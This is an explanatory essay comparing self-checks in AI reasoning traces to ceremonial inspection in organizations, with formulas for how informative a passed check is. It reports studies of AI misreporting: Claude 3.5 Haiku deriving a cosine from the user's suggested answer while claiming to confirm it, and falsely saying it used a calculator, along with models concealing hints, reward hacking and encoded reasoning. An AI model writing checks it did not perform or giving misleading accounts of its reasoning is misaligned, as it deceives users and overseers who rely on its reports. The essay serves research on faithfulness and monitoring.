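# Ceremonial self-checking in AI reasoning traces: when written verification is decoupled from the computation behind the answer

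## What are ceremonial procedures, and what are reasoning traces?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Since about 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace or chain-of-thought, and it can run from a few lines for an easy sum to dozens of pages for a hard problem. Traces often contain self-checks, passages in which the model writes something like "Wait, let me verify" and appears to go over its earlier steps again. Whether a self-check works as quality control depends on how it connects with the computation that produced the answer, which a reader of the trace cannot see.

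Half a century ago, sociologists observed that schools, hospitals and firms keep many procedures, including inspections, that have little effect on the work they officially govern. Organizations keep these procedures because outsiders expect them. Sociologists call such procedures ceremonial, and they call the lasting gap between a procedure and the work decoupling. A model's self-check might be ceremonial in a similar sense if it would have passed a wrong answer as readily as a right one. Nobody seems to have published work applying this theory to reasoning traces, so the comparison is an analogy that still needs testing.

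### Formal structure and legitimacy

The theory comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). It concerns formal structure, meaning an organization's chart of offices, departments and programs, and the goals and policies that tie these together. The usual explanation for it, which goes back to Max Weber, was that formal structure coordinates complicated work better than the alternatives. But researchers who observed organizations from the inside kept finding that staff broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspection systems were too vague to coordinate much. If formal structure does not coordinate the work, efficient coordination cannot be the whole reason organizations have it.

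Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations take much of the blueprint from their surroundings. In modern societies, the law, the professions and public opinion support ready-made ideas of what a proper organization contains, such as a personnel department or a safety program. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take for granted that they are rational, without looking at what they achieve. A myth in this sense need not be false. An organization that adopts the expected forms gains legitimacy, which means that an audience accepts it because the forms are present, whatever the results. In one of their examples, a company that attaches an econometric forecast to its plans looks sounder to investors, even if nobody reads or believes the forecast. When a plan fails, the managers can point to the forecast as proof that they acted prudently.

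According to their third proposition, organizations that build socially approved elements into their structure gain legitimacy, which increases their resources and chances of survival regardless of how well they produce anything. Families and governments keep using and funding schools and hospitals whether or not the students learn or the patients recover. An organization that leaves out an expected element loses legitimacy. For instance, large employers that arranged no medical care for their workers came to look negligent to insurers and courts.

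How far this holds depends on how easily outsiders can judge an organization's output. Meyer and Rowan describe a continuum. Producers whose customers can inspect what they buy are at one end, and their success often depends on efficiency. Schools, research units and government bureaus are at the other end, because their output is hard to appraise and their success depends on confidence. Car manufacturers fall somewhere between, since buyers can examine each car and legal action can discredit a car more easily than a high school graduate. An organization's place on the continuum is not permanently fixed by the nature of its product. Meyer and Rowan say that American schools once gave fairly specific training that outsiders judged by strict standards of efficiency, and later moved to loosely defined services that outsiders judge by certification.

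### Decoupling, good faith and the inspection that inspects little

Ceremonial rules get in the way of work because they are too general to fit every case. A sick worker must see a doctor who follows accepted procedures, and under the rule this matters more than whether the treatment helps. A bus company must serve its routes whether or not there are passengers. A required curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular class. The rules also come from different sources and contradict one another, so it may be impossible to follow them all.

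An organization in this position could defy the ceremony, shut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure does not fit its work, or promise to reform. Meyer and Rowan find each of these only a partial solution, mostly because it puts legitimacy or support at risk. In the stable solution, which is their fourth proposition, organizations decouple the elements of structure from activities and from each other. The structure stays in place for outsiders to see, while the staff do the work as circumstances require. Aligning structure and work more closely would only put the inefficiencies on public record. In their examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them and try to ignore information on cure rates, while schools produce students rather than learning and play down measures of achievement. Doctors and teachers work out of sight of managers, and colleagues informally settle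 what the official rules cannot.

Such an organization holds together through what Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence and good faith. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly, and people protect that assumption by avoiding awkward places, being discreet, and overlooking anomalies. The fifth proposition adds that the more an organization's structure derives from myths, the more elaborate its displays of confidence are. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", because people who commit themselves to the facade also commit themselves to making things work behind it. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society better or worse than tightly run ones.

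Their sixth proposition, the part of the theory closest to self-checks, is about inspection. Inspection is dangerous to a decoupled organization because it can turn up facts that damage legitimacy, and because inspecting at all implies that somebody doubts the staff's good faith. Yet society expects organizations to inspect and evaluate, so they cannot stop. Instead, they keep inspection to a minimum and make what remains ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this because they also find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to look into classrooms. People may sincerely mean these inspections, but the inspections reveal little about the work.

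The 1977 paper is a work of theory that uses hospitals and schools as illustrations. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, looked for decoupling in data. They followed stock repurchase programs at large American corporations over six years, when outsiders were pressing firms to show that they had their managers under control. Only some of the firms that adopted a program bought back shares. Ceremony also seems to need an audience that does not look too closely, which raises a problem for the theory. Tolbert and Zucker asked in 1996 whether a structure can keep its symbolic power once people widely know that it has almost no effect on what anyone does, and *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) raises the question again.

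### Rules that people follow to no purpose

A share repurchase plan that is never carried out is an example of what Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a rule but doesn't follow it. They argue that this has drawn attention away from means–ends decoupling, which is now more common and matters more. In means–ends decoupling, the organization follows the rule, but the rule doesn't serve its purpose. Bromley and Powell expect this where pressure to monitor is strong and it is hard to see how the means lead to the ends. Organizations in these conditions grow more complicated, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their core goals.

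*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) applies the distinction to strategic planning, a business practice that funders had begun to demand, in a random sample of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ninety-three of the charities had a plan or were writing their first, and what their directors called a strategic plan varied widely. Some charities lacked the will or the capacity to act on the plan. Others made planning a routine that had little to do with their mission. A later review, *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), gives clearer cases of honest effort that misses its goal. The British police introduced part-time working but gained only marginally more part-time posts, and the partners in a research consortium put substantial resources into a joint project that failed to reach its aim.

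Haack and Schoeneborn think that the two gaps should not share a name. They argue that policy–practice decoupling is about how audiences grant legitimacy, and that audiences will punish it if they start to monitor, whereas a means that does not reach its end is a technical failure that calls for better design. They also object on philosophical grounds. In the tradition behind Meyer and Rowan, people construct and revise ends, so there is no fixed point for a means to fall short of. The philosophical objection is weaker for a sum with one right answer, but the practical one applies well to checks. Someone has to make sure that a skipped check happens, while a careful check that never catches anything needs a different method.

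Auditing is the standard example of checking that people actually carry out but that may still fail to serve its purpose. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power (1997) described how auditing in Britain and North America had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, and attributed this to political demands for accountability and control. Organizations respond by creating audit committees and audit officers to deal with the auditors. Bromley and colleagues use this as an example of a practice that organizations implement fully but keep separate from their main business. Employees supply the information auditors ask for even when doing so is unrelated to performance or harms it.

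Auditing keeps growing even though practitioners and academics complain about it. In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) attributes this growth to the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an outsider retrace how a result came about, because making such records disposes people to make more of them. Power allows that auditing may add value. A reasoning trace resembles an audit trail in that it also lets an outsider retrace a result. But a firm keeps an audit trail for the auditor and could do its business without it, while a model uses its trace to reach the answer.

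### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the procedure as a single function that the computer applies over and over. Let $S_0$ be the user's question, $S_k$ the question together with the $k$ tokens written so far, and $M$ the model. Then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

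where $\oplus$ means that the new token goes on the end. The model reads everything so far, performs a fixed amount of computation, and emits one token. That token becomes part of the input for the next round. The computation inside a round runs through many layers of numerical operations, and none of it appears in the text except the token that comes out.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this by asking the reader to imagine being in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results, you would do several steps in your head before writing a word, and you might invent abbreviations that only you understand. A visitor who read the board afterward would see useful notes but could still misjudge how you had worked.

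The text so far is the only thing that carries information from one step of generation to the next, but it doesn't show everything the model can use. To generate each token, the model recomputes its internal results for all the earlier tokens or, in practice, reads the same values from a cache. Something it worked out at an early token can therefore influence a much later one without appearing in the trace. This matters for determining when a model arrived at its answer.

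A reasoning trace is English text that reads like a description of someone working. The model also uses it as input for further computation. The model can do only so much in each round, but by writing down a partial result and reading it back, it can solve problems that would not fit into a single round.

Levy and colleagues use a toy example to show that a written record can help a program compute an answer without explaining how it did so. A simple program computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) by working out each number from all those before it. The program needs the first five numbers to get the sixth, but they don't explain how it got 42, because the multiplications and additions are missing. Another program could add ten to every number as it writes and subtract ten as it reads. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would be just as useful to the program but would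 mislead anyone else. They suggest that a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise serve a model as a code for something other than reconsidering.

That argument is about what is possible. But Levy and colleagues themselves point out that a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may tend to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, and that an elaborate private code would require extra computation. Experiments will have to determine how far real traces depart from their plain meaning.

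### Training on answers that a computer can check

Models first learn from large collections of text, which include worked solutions and people thinking aloud. Long traces full of self-checks come largely from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and rewards strengthen whatever it did before succeeding. The clearest public account of an early system is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained R1 and its experimental forerunner, R1-Zero.

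R1-Zero was trained on mathematics, programming and logic problems, where a computer can check the result. For a mathematical problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a simple rule compared it with the known solution. The reward was the equally weighted sum of a score for accuracy and a score for following the required format. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning because it had observed that models under large-scale training tend to learn to get high scores from such a grader without doing what their designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

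In a training step, roughly, the model writes several complete attempts at the same question, each with a trace and a final answer, and the scoring program scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) stress in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that nothing in this procedure guarantees that the trace is correct. An attempt that reaches the right answer through a mistaken step earns the same reward as a sound one, and if a successful attempt contains an idle self-check, training reinforces that too. On Meyer and Rowan's continuum, the final answer is at the well-inspected end, while hardly anyone inspects the trace.

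*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists self-verification among the behaviors that emerged in R1-Zero without explicit instruction. The best-known example, which the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reprints, comes from an intermediate stage of training: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek took the passage as a sign of growing reasoning ability. Kambhampati and colleagues think this is a mistake. They argue that a person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has already happened in their mind, whereas the model's next round of computation differs from the previous one only in having that word in its input. This is a good objection to treating the word as evidence of an insight, but it leaves open whether having the word in the input changes what the model computes next.

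Before releasing R1, DeepSeek also trained the model, first on examples of worked reasoning and then with an added reward for keeping to one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English with Chinese. It finished with a round of training on human preferences, so R1's traces partly reflect what people like to read. DeepSeek published these traces in full, while OpenAI hid those of its model o1 and sometimes offered a tidied summary instead. A self-check in such a summary may come from the summarizing, so research on self-checking needs the raw text.

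A short invented trace shows what the raw text can look like. The question is how many usable seats a cinema has if it has 17 rows of 24 seats and 39 seats are broken.

> There are 17 rows of 24 seats. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so that makes 408 seats. Now take away the broken ones: 408 − 39 = 369. Wait, let me verify that. 17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 39 = 369. Yes, that checks out. The answer is 369.

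The self-check runs from "Wait" to "checks out". It is confirmatory because it leaves the earlier result unchanged. It would have been corrective if the first pass had arrived at 379 and the second had replaced it with 369. The model may have multiplied again when it wrote "17 × 24 = 408" the second time, or it may have copied the 408 from two lines above, and the text would be the same either way.

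### Faithfulness

Researchers discuss this uncertainty in terms of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace matches the process that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how fluent and convincing an explanation seems to people. The cinema trace is plausible, but it is faithful only if the model reached 369 by something like the steps in the text, and its self-check is faithful only if the model did some verifying.

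Nobody can read a model's computation directly, so every measurement of faithfulness relies on a proxy, and the choice of proxy affects the result. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two definitions that researchers use. Under the weaker one, a trace counts as faithful if its steps agree with the correct chain of reasoning from question to answer. The cinema trace would meet this definition, but so would a trace that the model wrote to fit an answer it already had, because the steps only have to be correct, whether or not they helped produce the answer.

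The stronger definition requires an intervention. An experimenter changes a step in the middle of the trace, so that it no longer follows from the question, and checks whether the final answer changes. Suppose the experimenter changes the 408 in the cinema trace to 418 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 379, the answer depended on the written step. If it still answers 369, it got the number some other way, perhaps by working the problem out again from the question. In a trace that goes on to check itself, a return to 369 could also mean that the check caught the error, so the experimenter has to look at where the correction happens. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another approach, which changes the question instead of the trace. If the trace presents a fact as decisive, the experimenter changes that fact and sees whether the model's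 behavior changes as the trace implied it would.

Levy and colleagues state without qualification that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation of the computation. The studies they collect, in which models left out factors that had influenced the answer or disregarded details they had written, support the slightly weaker claim that a reader cannot rely on a trace to be faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of unfaithfulness in reasoning models, notes in its review of earlier work that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. There may also be a limit to how faithful a trace can become. Levy and colleagues point out that the same tokens have to carry the computation forward and describe it to a reader, and the notes most useful for the computation may not be the ones that describe it best.

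## What would make a model's self-check ceremonial?

In the cinema example, the model calculated that 369 seats were usable, wrote "Wait, let me verify that", went over the sums and found no errors. Calling this check ceremonial could mean that the model had already settled on 369 when the check began, that it would have answered 369 even if the check had come out differently, or that checks of this sort pass wrong results as readily as right ones. The first concerns timing, the second influence and the third sensitivity, and a check can do badly on one and well on another.

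A passed self-check is evidence that the answer is right only if the check is sensitive to errors, meaning that it is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. This is separate from whether the check influences the answer. A working smoke alarm has no influence on a night without smoke. Setting off the siren by hand shows that people leave the building when they hear it, but not that the sensor reacts to smoke. Testing the sensor requires holding smoke near it and confirming that the alarm stays quiet in clean air. Similarly, testing a model's self-check for sensitivity requires running it on both wrong and right answers.

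### Timing, influence and sensitivity

Researchers find out when a model settled on its answer by looking for commitment, the point in a trace after which an observer can read off the eventual answer and it no longer changes. One method is forced answering, in which researchers cut the trace short and make the model answer at once. Another is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the eventual answer from the model's internal activations. Suppose these methods show that the model was going to answer 369 from its third sentence on, and the check came after that. Almost any check that confirms a result will look like this, because the answer is the same before and after it. If the check had caught an error, the answer would have changed there and commitment would have come later. If a study finds many checks after commitment, the checks may therefore have been idle, or the answers may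 already have been right, leaving no errors to catch.

Testing whether a self-check influences the answer requires an intervention. An experimenter can replace "Yes, that checks out" with "No, it should be 379" and see whether the model now answers 379. If it does, the check has influence, but that influence doesn't help the model if its checks reject right answers as often as wrong ones. Conversely, a model could write that 379 is wrong and that the answer should be 369, then answer 379 anyway. A reader would learn something from that check even though it didn't improve the model's answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed numbers earlier in a trace, left a correct self-check in place, and had the model answer. In one example the model gave a wrong answer despite the check, and in another it followed the check and recovered the right answer.

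Sensitivity is a property of many checks taken together. An experimenter measures it by comparing how often the model's checks pass right results with how often they pass wrong ones. A single trace can't show this, so "ceremonial" properly describes how a model checks a certain kind of problem, and one "checks out" can only be an instance of it.

### What a pass is worth

Let $p$ be the chance that a result is wrong just before the check. Let $s$ be the detection rate, the share of wrong results in which the check reports a problem, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of right results in which it does so. A result can pass because it is wrong and the check misses the error, which has probability $p(1-s)$, or because it is right and the check raises no false alarm, which has probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. Adding the two gives the pass rate:

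$$P(\text{pass}) = p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f) = 1 - ps - (1-p)f.$$

The chance that a result is wrong after it has passed is the share of all passes that are missed errors:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Take 10,000 answers of which 500 are wrong, so that $p = 0.05$. The table shows what four different checks would do with them.

| Detection rate $s$ | False-alarm rate $f$ | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Answers passed | Chance of error after a pass |
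|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 400 | 95 | 9,505 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 25 | 475 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 500 | 0 | 9,500 | 0% |
| 0% | 5.3% | 0 | 500 | 9,500 | 5.3% |

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong. Four very different checks could each pass about 95% of its answers. The first flags 80% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, so an answer that passes has only about a 1% chance of being wrong. The second flags 5% of both, so it is ceremonial, because an answer that passes is still 5% likely to be wrong. The third flags every wrong answer and no right ones, and the fourth flags only right answers. A high confirmation rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's self-checks work.

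Passing the self-check multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, where $s$ is the probability that the check flags a wrong answer and $f$ is the probability that it flags a correct one. When $s = f$, this factor is one, so a pass provides no information about whether the answer is correct.

The pass rate becomes more useful next to other facts. If somebody knows the error rate, the pass rate sets a ceiling on detection. Suppose checks pass 99% of answers when 5% are wrong. They flag at most 100 answers out of 10,000 while 500 are wrong, so they catch at most a fifth of the errors. It also helps to see how the pass rate moves as problems get harder. Rearranging the first formula gives

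$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-f) - p(s-f).$$

If half the answers are wrong, the check with $s = 0.80$ and $f = 0.01$ passes only about 60% of all answers, while the check with both rates at 5% still passes 95%. A confirmation rate that stays level while the error rate climbs suggests that the check is ceremonial. It doesn't prove it, because errors on hard problems may also be harder to detect, in which case $s$ falls as $p$ rises.

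People who build monitors, models that read another model's trace and flag misbehavior, also face high pass rates that mean little. According to *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI score a monitor by $s(1-f)$, where $s$ is the share of bad cases it flags and $f$ is the share of good cases it flags. A monitor that never flags anything scores zero, but one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25. For self-checks, the difference $s - f$ is easier to interpret because it is zero exactly when a pass carries no information.

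### Checks that never happen and checks that cannot work

A low $s - f$ can have two causes, which match the two gaps that *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* distinguishes. In policy–practice decoupling, the model writes that it is checking but doesn't check. For example, it writes "17 × 24 = 408" a second time by copying the line above. In means–ends decoupling, the model does the work again, but the work can't catch the error that occurred. For example, if the model misread 17 rows as 19, it could multiply 19 by 24 again, get 456 both times, and pass the wrong answer.

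Changing the first 408 to 418, the same edit that tests faithfulness, also distinguishes copying from recalculating, because a copied check will repeat 418 and a real multiplication will give 408. This test would not reveal that checks miss misreadings, because the multiplication is still done correctly. The overall detection rate, $s$, depends on which errors the model makes. If one error in ten is an arithmetic slip and the rest are misreadings, and checks catch 90% of slips and no misreadings, then $s$ is only 9%, but an experiment that planted only slips would measure 90%.

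The remedies also differ, as Haack and Schoeneborn said of organizations, and one can interfere with the other. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that making organizations follow a rule can widen the gap between the rule and its purpose. His cases are voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on certified wood and fish. To stop firms from taking the label without changing their behavior, standard-setters write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives. Such rules fit varied local conditions badly, so firms may achieve less even as they comply more. By analogy, a developer who rewarded every visible recalculation might get a model that really does redo its arithmetic but doesn't catch misreadings any more often.

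Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, use "decoupling" in a different sense. In first-order decoupling, a machine produces text without the human activity that used to give such text its value, as with a generated condolence note. Second-order decoupling follows when this separates purposes that one text used to serve together. A student essay, for example, gave evidence of what the student knew and also taught the student to think. An oral exam can restore the evidence but not the practice in building an argument. Their subject is human institutions, but a self-check can also serve two purposes, as evidence for a reader or as an exercise that makes the model compute something it otherwise wouldn't. The arithmetic above concerns its value as evidence.

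### What the existing labels measure

Researchers use several terms, with different meanings, for reasoning text that does less than it appears to do. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a trace performative when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing without disclosing this. At each point in a trace, they compare what a probe or a forced answer reveals with what a second language model can tell from the text alone, and they use the gap between the two as their measure. The measure depends on both when the model commits to an answer and whether the text discloses it. A trace that opened with "The answer is B, and here is why" would therefore show early commitment but no gap.

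In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning step epiphenomenal if it comes after the commitment boundary, the sentence at which the model's confidence jumps most, and leaves the probability of the final answer essentially unchanged. The definition deliberately excludes correctness, because they compare each forced answer with the one the model gave after its full trace, whether or not that answer was right. They also warn against treating the later steps as useless, since those steps might adjust the model's confidence or help it with a follow-up question.

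Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no causal effect on the answer. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and measure how much the model's probability of giving its original answer changes, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. Their score averages the sizes of the two changes and ignores their direction, so a step that leads the model into a mistake scores as high as one that corrects a mistake. The measurement with altered earlier steps is close to a test of sensitivity, since it shows whether a good check can overcome bad work. But the model wrote that check when its work was still sound, and sensitivity depends on whether it would write such a check after making a mistake.

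Liu and colleagues sort faulty traces into three kinds. In post-hoc reasoning, the model reaches its answer before the trace or early in it, and the rest is justification. In encoded reasoning, the trace does real work through a private code. In internalized reasoning, the model computes while it writes, and the words are about something else. Each kind has its own test, and all the tests compare the probability of the model's answer before and after a change to the trace. The test for post-hoc reasoning, called necessity, removes the trace altogether:

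$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{none}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{none}})},$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability of the answer with the trace and $p_{\text{none}}$ the probability without it. If removing the trace drops the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, necessity is about 0.91. If the probability stays at 0.9, necessity is zero and the model didn't need the trace. The other two tests paraphrase the trace, which should break a code, or swap it for reasoning about an unrelated problem, which should do no harm if the words were idle.

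The tests were tried on versions of a small model, each trained to have one of the faults. One version was given the answer in the question, another learned from traces rewritten with a codebook, and a third learned to write about a different puzzle from the one it was solving. Each test detected the fault it was meant for, though the signals appeared at different speeds during training and the one for encoded reasoning sometimes faded. Because the faults were artificial, the results are little evidence of how common they are in ordinary models. Internalized reasoning, the third fault, is still relevant to self-checks, because a model might benefit from the extra computation that writing "Wait, let me verify" allows without using the content of the check.

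"Confabulated" is a looser word from neurology, where it describes sincere but invented accounts. It doesn't seem to have its own test in this field. The closest term that does is "post-hoc reasoning".

| Label | Timing | Influence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative (Boppana and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Epiphenomenal (Scalena and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decorative (Zhao and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
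| Post-hoc (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, for the whole trace | Yes, for the whole trace | No |
| Confabulated | Implied | Implied | No |

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on sensitivity by comparing the reasoning that models write for opposite answers to the same question. With framing phrases removed, texts for opposite answers were about 96% as similar to each other as texts for the same answer. When only one answer can be right, reasoning that barely changes with the answer gives a reader little help in identifying the right one. But a general measure of similarity may mostly reflect the shared subject matter, and a single "not" can change the result of a check. The study also found a weak but real signal in the confidence models expressed.

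### Where the analogy is weak

The same parameters produce a model's first pass and its check, so it has no separate managers and workers, like those in Meyer and Rowan's organizations, who might hide problems from a supervisor or overlook them out of tact. This suggests that many checks fail simply because whatever made the model misread 17 as 19 still affects it when it rereads the question. A school inspector could usually learn more by visiting a classroom, but a model may have no equivalent way to check its work.

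Legitimacy is also a problem for the comparison, because organizations have an interest in being accepted and there is no evident reason to think a model does. Training rewards might play the same role, but that would have to be shown. How audiences respond is easier to study. Meyer and Rowan proposed an experiment in which banks decide how much to lend to firms that differ only in features such as whether their plans include econometric projections. An experimenter could likewise give readers the same solution with and without a self-check and ask how much they trust it. If the check raised their trust equally for right and wrong solutions, it would be conferring legitimacy in the theory's sense, whatever happened inside the model.

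The largest difference from ceremony in companies is that what a model writes becomes input to its later computation. On three kinds of puzzle tested by Liu and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-4B got 15 to 18% right without a trace and 92 to 100% with one. They picked the puzzles for having such a gap, so the figures are not typical of all tasks, but they rule out the idea that anything more than certain passages of a trace is ceremonial. Even an empty announcement might help, because "let me verify" becomes part of the input and may make real verification more likely in the next sentence. Haack and Schoeneborn describe something similar in companies, where critics hold managers to their public promises to behave better, and the managers' behavior comes to match what they said. That effect depends on other people's expectations, whereas a model's words affect its next computation directly.

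However, a model is easier to test than a hospital. An experimenter can restart it from the same sentence a thousand times with one number changed and count how often the check reports an error, so a laboratory can estimate $s$ and $f$. The sociologists had to argue from cases and surveys partly because they couldn't rerun a hospital in this way.

### A prediction about answers that are hard to judge

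Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony to flourish where output is hard to appraise. Wijen expects means–ends decoupling above all in fields he calls opaque, where outsiders struggle to see what firms do, connect it with results, and measure those results. For example, supermarket shoppers cannot tell from the fruit how the grower treated the workers. Applied to models, the theory predicts that $s - f$ will be smallest on tasks where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones, such as giving advice or summarizing a body of research, and largest on arithmetic and programming tasks where a computer can test the answer.

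A task can be hard to do but easy to judge, or the reverse. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying them together. A summary of a long report is easy to write but hard to judge. Boppana and colleagues found more performative reasoning on easy recall questions than on difficult graduate-level science questions. This does not count against the theory, because both sets were multiple-choice questions with known answers, and so about equally easy to judge, and because the finding concerns timing. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on model family than on task difficulty, but they tested only mathematics, logic and multiple-choice science, where a program can mark the answers.

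A fair test would hold difficulty roughly constant and vary how easy the answers are to judge. But when answers are hard to judge, experimenters also struggle to tell which ones are wrong, so they can't calculate $s$ or $f$. They can partly avoid this problem by planting errors, such as a reversed finding in a summary, and counting how often the model's checks flag the altered version and the original. The prediction fails if checks on summaries and advice distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as checks on sums do.

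## Can a written check hide how the answer was reached?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined what happened inside a model while it wrote that it was confirming a calculation. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. In their example, a user asks for $\lfloor 5\cos(23423) \rfloor$, five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down to a whole number. The user says they worked it out by hand and got 4, but want to be sure.

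Haiku can't compute this cosine directly, but it wrote out a solution in six short steps. It noted that a cosine is between −1 and 1, so five times a cosine is between −5 and 5, and that "floor" means rounding down. It then gave the cosine of 23,423 as about 0.8, multiplied that by five to get 4, and rounded down to 4. The trace ends with "So the answer is 4, confirming your calculation."

The right answer is 3. With the angle in radians, as is usual in mathematics, the cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78. If the user meant degrees, the answer would be 4, but the cosine would be 0.92, so 0.8 is wrong either way. However, 0.8 is exactly 4 divided by 5, so writing it down makes the last line come out as 4.

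### How the researchers traced the 0.8

The artificial neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one is usually involved in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and an active one often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a particular number or the operation of dividing by 5. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw an attribution graph, which maps how the features influence one another as the model produces the next token.

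This graph covers the moment when Haiku had written that the cosine was about "0." and was about to write the 8. One path begins at the 4 in the user's message. Another begins at the 5, which appears in the question and in the model's earlier line about multiplying by 5. The two paths lead to features for dividing by 5 and for the fact that 4/5 is 0.8, which push the model toward writing 8. So the model divided the user's answer, 4, by the 5 it was going to multiply by, and presented the result as the cosine.

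The graph describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the real network by suppressing groups of features. Without suppression, Haiku gave the digit 8 a probability of 67%. They suppressed five groups one at a time, and each time a different digit became the most likely. They also varied the number that the user claimed to have found, and the model consistently wrote steps that ended at that number.

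The researchers compared this with two other prompts. When the question had $\sqrt{0.64}$ in place of the cosine, the graph showed the model actually computing the square root of 64, and it still got this right when the researchers changed the user's number. That trace ended with a statement that the user's hand calculation was correct, in nearly the same words as the cosine trace. When the prompt asked for the cosine without suggesting an answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave −0.8939. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though they say their method could have missed one.

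Confirming a calculation means working out the result independently and comparing it with the original. Haiku derived its result from the user's, so the comparison could not have failed. If Haiku would have confirmed any number the user offered, its detection rate and false-alarm rate on this kind of problem are both close to zero, which makes the check ceremonial. The check is also a case of policy–practice decoupling, because the model announced it and didn't carry it out.

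The 4 in this experiment came from the user, so the model was not strictly checking its own work. A model that does check its own work is in a similar position, because its earlier result is also in the text it reads. It could work backwards from that result in the same way, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

### What a single traced example can show

One example is enough to show that a model can write "confirming your calculation" without doing a calculation, but it can't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They picked the cases that worked, and in this one they already had a good guess about what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model used the user's number, because their method doesn't trace how a model directs its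 attention to earlier words.

This method is mostly impractical for long traces. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, reports that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work. It also gives a second example of a mismatch, this time without a hint. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes the last digit. When asked how it did this, it describes carrying the 1, as taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

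Probes take less work than attribution graphs and can cover many more questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models from several families multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring one option. Some models switched to that option and wrote a justification that left out the hint, so the pattern is not limited to Haiku or to cosine problems. Probes could identify this motivated reasoning even where it was hard to tell from the trace, and some did so before the model had written any of the trace.

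### Hints that change the answer

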